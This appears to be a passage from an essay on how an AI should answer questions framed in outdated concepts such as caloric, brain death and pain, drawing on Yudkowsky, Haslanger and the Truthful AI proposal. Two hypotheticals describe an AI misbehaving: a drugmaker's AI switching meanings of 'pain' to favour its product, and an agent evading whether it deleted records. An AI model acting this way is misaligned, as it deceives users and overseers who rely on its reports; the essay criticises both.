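The answer starts with the burning so that the asker doesn't conclude the log is useless. If he were a chemist working with metals, the answerer should add that a metal gains weight when it turns into a calx, since he might otherwise expect it to lose weight.

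The question about the stove and the pot lacks some ordinary information, namely how much water there is and how much warmer it got. Suppose the asker says that a litre of water went from 20 °C to 100 °C:

> The water took in about 335,000 joules of heat, enough to melt a kilogram of ice. Heat plays the role you expect caloric to play here, but it isn't a fluid, and a steam engine converts some of it into work.

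The answer leaves out entropy, the other candidate, because someone heating a pot has no use for it.

To the Newtonian who asks about the proton at 60% of the speed of light:

> The proton has a rest mass of 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, which is the same at every speed, and a relativistic mass of 2.09 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, which grows with its speed. At ordinary speeds the two are almost equal, so Newton needed only one. The larger figure is the one to use for working out how a magnet will bend the proton's path.

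I included the last sentence because he may be working on an accelerator. In a magnetic field of 1 tesla at right angles to its path, this proton moves in a circle with a radius of about 2.35 metres. If he used the rest mass in Newton's formulas, he would get 1.88 metres, and the proton would miss his detector.

To someone who asks how many species of giraffe there are:

> The IUCN, which assesses how close species are to extinction, recognizes four species of giraffe: northern, reticulated, Masai and southern. Some zoologists count differently because biologists define "species" in more than one way.

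This suits the many people who leave the meaning of "species" to zoologists. A lawyer working on the US Endangered Species Act needs to hear about the seven proposed listings instead.

To someone who asks whether a friend believes it will rain:

> Yes, I think so. She checked the forecast this morning and took her umbrella.

The answer is "yes" whether a belief is a separately stored state or a pattern in what she says and does. If an AI had good evidence that there are no beliefs, it couldn't honestly say "yes". It could still say that she has taken her umbrella and will tell anyone who asks that it is going to rain.

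### When people's values depend on the word

Before hospitals had ventilators, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function all stopped within minutes of each other, so people rarely had to ask which of them determined whether someone was alive. A ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after her whole brain has permanently stopped working. The word "alive" in "Is she alive?" then has at least two candidate referents, and they give opposite answers. California issued a death certificate for 13-year-old Jahi McMath dated December 2013, and New Jersey issued another dated June 2018. New Jersey law accommodates families whose religion rejects a diagnosis of death based on the brain.

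The procedure works for some people who ask whether such a patient is alive. A transplant surgeon needs to know the patient's legal status. A brother deciding whether to fly home to talk to her needs to know that she will never wake up. But her parents may be asking whether they still owe her what parents owe a living child, and expecting the word "alive" to settle it. An answerer can't determine which candidate the parents ought to care about by learning more about her heart or brain.

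A better theory could split other such words, including "consent". In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that people choosing a treatment for lung cancer preferred surgery more often when told the chance of surviving it than when told the chance of dying. Suppose an AI can predict that a patient who agreed to an operation would have refused it if the doctor had described the same risks differently. She consented if consent requires only that she understood the risks and said yes, but not if it requires a decision that would stay the same under a fair change of wording.

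#### Carrying values over

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. He imagines people who value heat for its own sake and then learn that it is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should value that motion, since it is what heat was all along, rather than despair at living in a universe without real heat.

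He also argues that "There is really no such thing as heat" is less purely descriptive than it looks, because it amounts to telling people to stop caring about warmth. This matters for how an AI words a correction. If its theory replaced pain with five states and it told a nurse that there was no such thing as pain, she could reasonably take this as advice to withhold morphine.

The default gives less guidance when a word has several counterparts. Yudkowsky concedes that if people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, it might not be obvious which of the two they should keep valuing. If people had come to value caloric fluid in particular, he would prefer that they go back to the feelings about warmth they had before they heard of caloric and attach those to heat, rather than look for the most similar fluid, perhaps electricity. He leaves open how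 much of a person's explicit moral theory to preserve.

The girl's parents could also try going back, by asking what they valued in her before they knew that a heart could keep beating after the brain had stopped working. Many parents would think of someone who could recognise them, which favours the brain. Others would think of a breathing body with a soul, and the method doesn't show that they are wrong.

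Arbital introduces a related idea, extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew all the facts), by asking whether, if someone asks for orange juice and you know there is none in the refrigerator, you should bring him lemonade. A good host would say that there is no orange juice and offer the lemonade. An AI should do the same with values. It can tell people what comes closest to the thing they cared about, but it shouldn't make the substitution without telling them.

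#### Choosing a better concept

Some philosophers would ask what we want to use the word "alive" for. This approach, called conceptual engineering, treats concepts as tools that people can assess and improve. In an influential 2000 essay, Sally Haslanger asked what we want to use concepts of race and gender for, and proposed definitions meant to help people recognise and fight injustice.

A Harvard committee did something similar for death in 1968, when it proposed counting patients in an irreversible coma as dead. The reasons it gave were that such patients burdened families and hospitals, and that the old definition could cause controversy over organs for transplant. These may be good reasons to adopt a new rule, but parents who hear only "She is dead" may think that doctors discovered this the way they discover a tumour.

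Cappelen argued in his 2018 book *Fixing Language* that changes in meaning are largely outside anyone's control, so conceptual engineers can't expect to achieve much. An AI system that talks to hundreds of millions of people might have far more influence over a word than any philosopher has. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude could have an outsized effect on society if it nudged so many people towards its own views.

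#### Returning the choice

The answerer can instead describe the candidates and leave the choice to the people concerned. OpenAI generally wants its models to set out the relevant laws and views on a moral question without taking a stance, although it wants a clear "no" to whether slavery should be legal. An AI could tell the parents:

> Her brain has permanently stopped working, and she will not wake up. The ventilator is keeping her heart beating. The law here counts her as dead. Some religious traditions hold that a person is alive while her heart beats. If yours does, the hospital can tell you what it is able to do.

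This seems better than choosing for the parents, who can understand every word of it. Carrying values over seems the better default when a word has one good counterpart, as "heat" does, because there is little left to choose. Conceptual engineering can help people who have to write a new law, provided they know they are making a rule.

Some decisions have to be made before anyone has time to reflect. Suppose a nurse asks whether an unresponsive man is in pain, and the AI finds that he has some of the states people call pain and lacks others. It should tell her so, and recommend treating him if painkillers are safe for him. Giving painkillers to a man who doesn't need them is usually a much smaller mistake than leaving a man in agony.

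### The power to choose a referent

An answerer that chooses between candidates can abuse the choice. Suppose a drug leaves patients still feeling their pain but no longer minding it. If someone asks the manufacturer's AI whether the drug stops pain, the AI can say "yes", using "pain" to mean the distress. Asked about a competitor's drug with the same effect, it can say "no", using "pain" to mean the sensation. By Field's rule neither answer is true or false, so a ban on false statements wouldn't prevent this.

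*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues, distinguished truthfulness (whether what a system says is true) from honesty (whether it says what it believes). They favoured a standard of truthfulness, partly because an AI's beliefs are hard to establish. The standard would prohibit "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They also warned that political interests might capture the institutions that judge AI systems, and that a standard might entrench mistaken beliefs.

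*Truthfulness standards and credibility* adds that any such standard rewards an AI for being credible to its judges, which isn't quite the same as being right. In a discussion of *Truthful AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one suggestion was to let people choose among competing evaluation bodies. One objection was that this might split the internet into rival regimes of censorship and propaganda.

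Testers could check for the drug manufacturer's trick without deciding what "pain" refers to, by asking the AI the same question about both drugs and seeing whether it uses the word in the same sense each time. OpenAI already requires that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user words the question. A similar rule could require that the choice of candidate not depend on who profits from it. Auditors could enforce it more easily if the AI had to name the candidate it used.

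### Can the asker check the translation?

Someone who doesn't know the better theory can't easily distinguish a faithful translation from a merely plausible one. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander describes a way to test a Chinese interpreter you suspect of making things up. You play him a recording in Japanese without telling him, and if he translates it as smoothly as everything else, he is probably faking. Testers could likewise invent a substance and ask an AI how much of it a log contains. An AI that gives a figure can't be trusted to notice when a word refers to nothing. But an AI could pass this test and still translate "caloric" badly.

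The recommended answers about the log and the pot therefore include predictions that the asker can test by melting ice. If the predictions come true, he has some reason, though not a strong one, to trust the AI about things he can't test. The human simulator in the ELK report would also be right wherever people could check. No experiment will show the girl's parents that an AI chose the wrong sense of "alive", which is another reason for the AI not to choose one.

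### Corrections as evasions

An AI that has learned to question people's terms can also do so to avoid awkward questions. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent whether it deleted the customer records. It replies that "deleted" isn't well defined, because the computer has only marked the space on the disk as free. Many computers do work this way, but the reply is an evasion. Anthropic considers it a violation of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and calls this "epistemic cowardice".

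Under the procedure, an AI may say that an answer depends on what a word means only if it can give two meanings the asker might reasonably intend, each with a different answer. If nobody can open the records any more, the agent has deleted them in every sense the engineer is likely to care about, and it should say "yes". If there is a backup, the agent should say that it deleted the records from the live database but last night's backup still contains them.

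The same test applies to philosophical objections. If someone asks "Does she believe it will rain?" and an AI replies by questioning whether beliefs exist, the AI should be able to say what the asker would do differently if there were none. If he would do nothing differently, he didn't need the objection.
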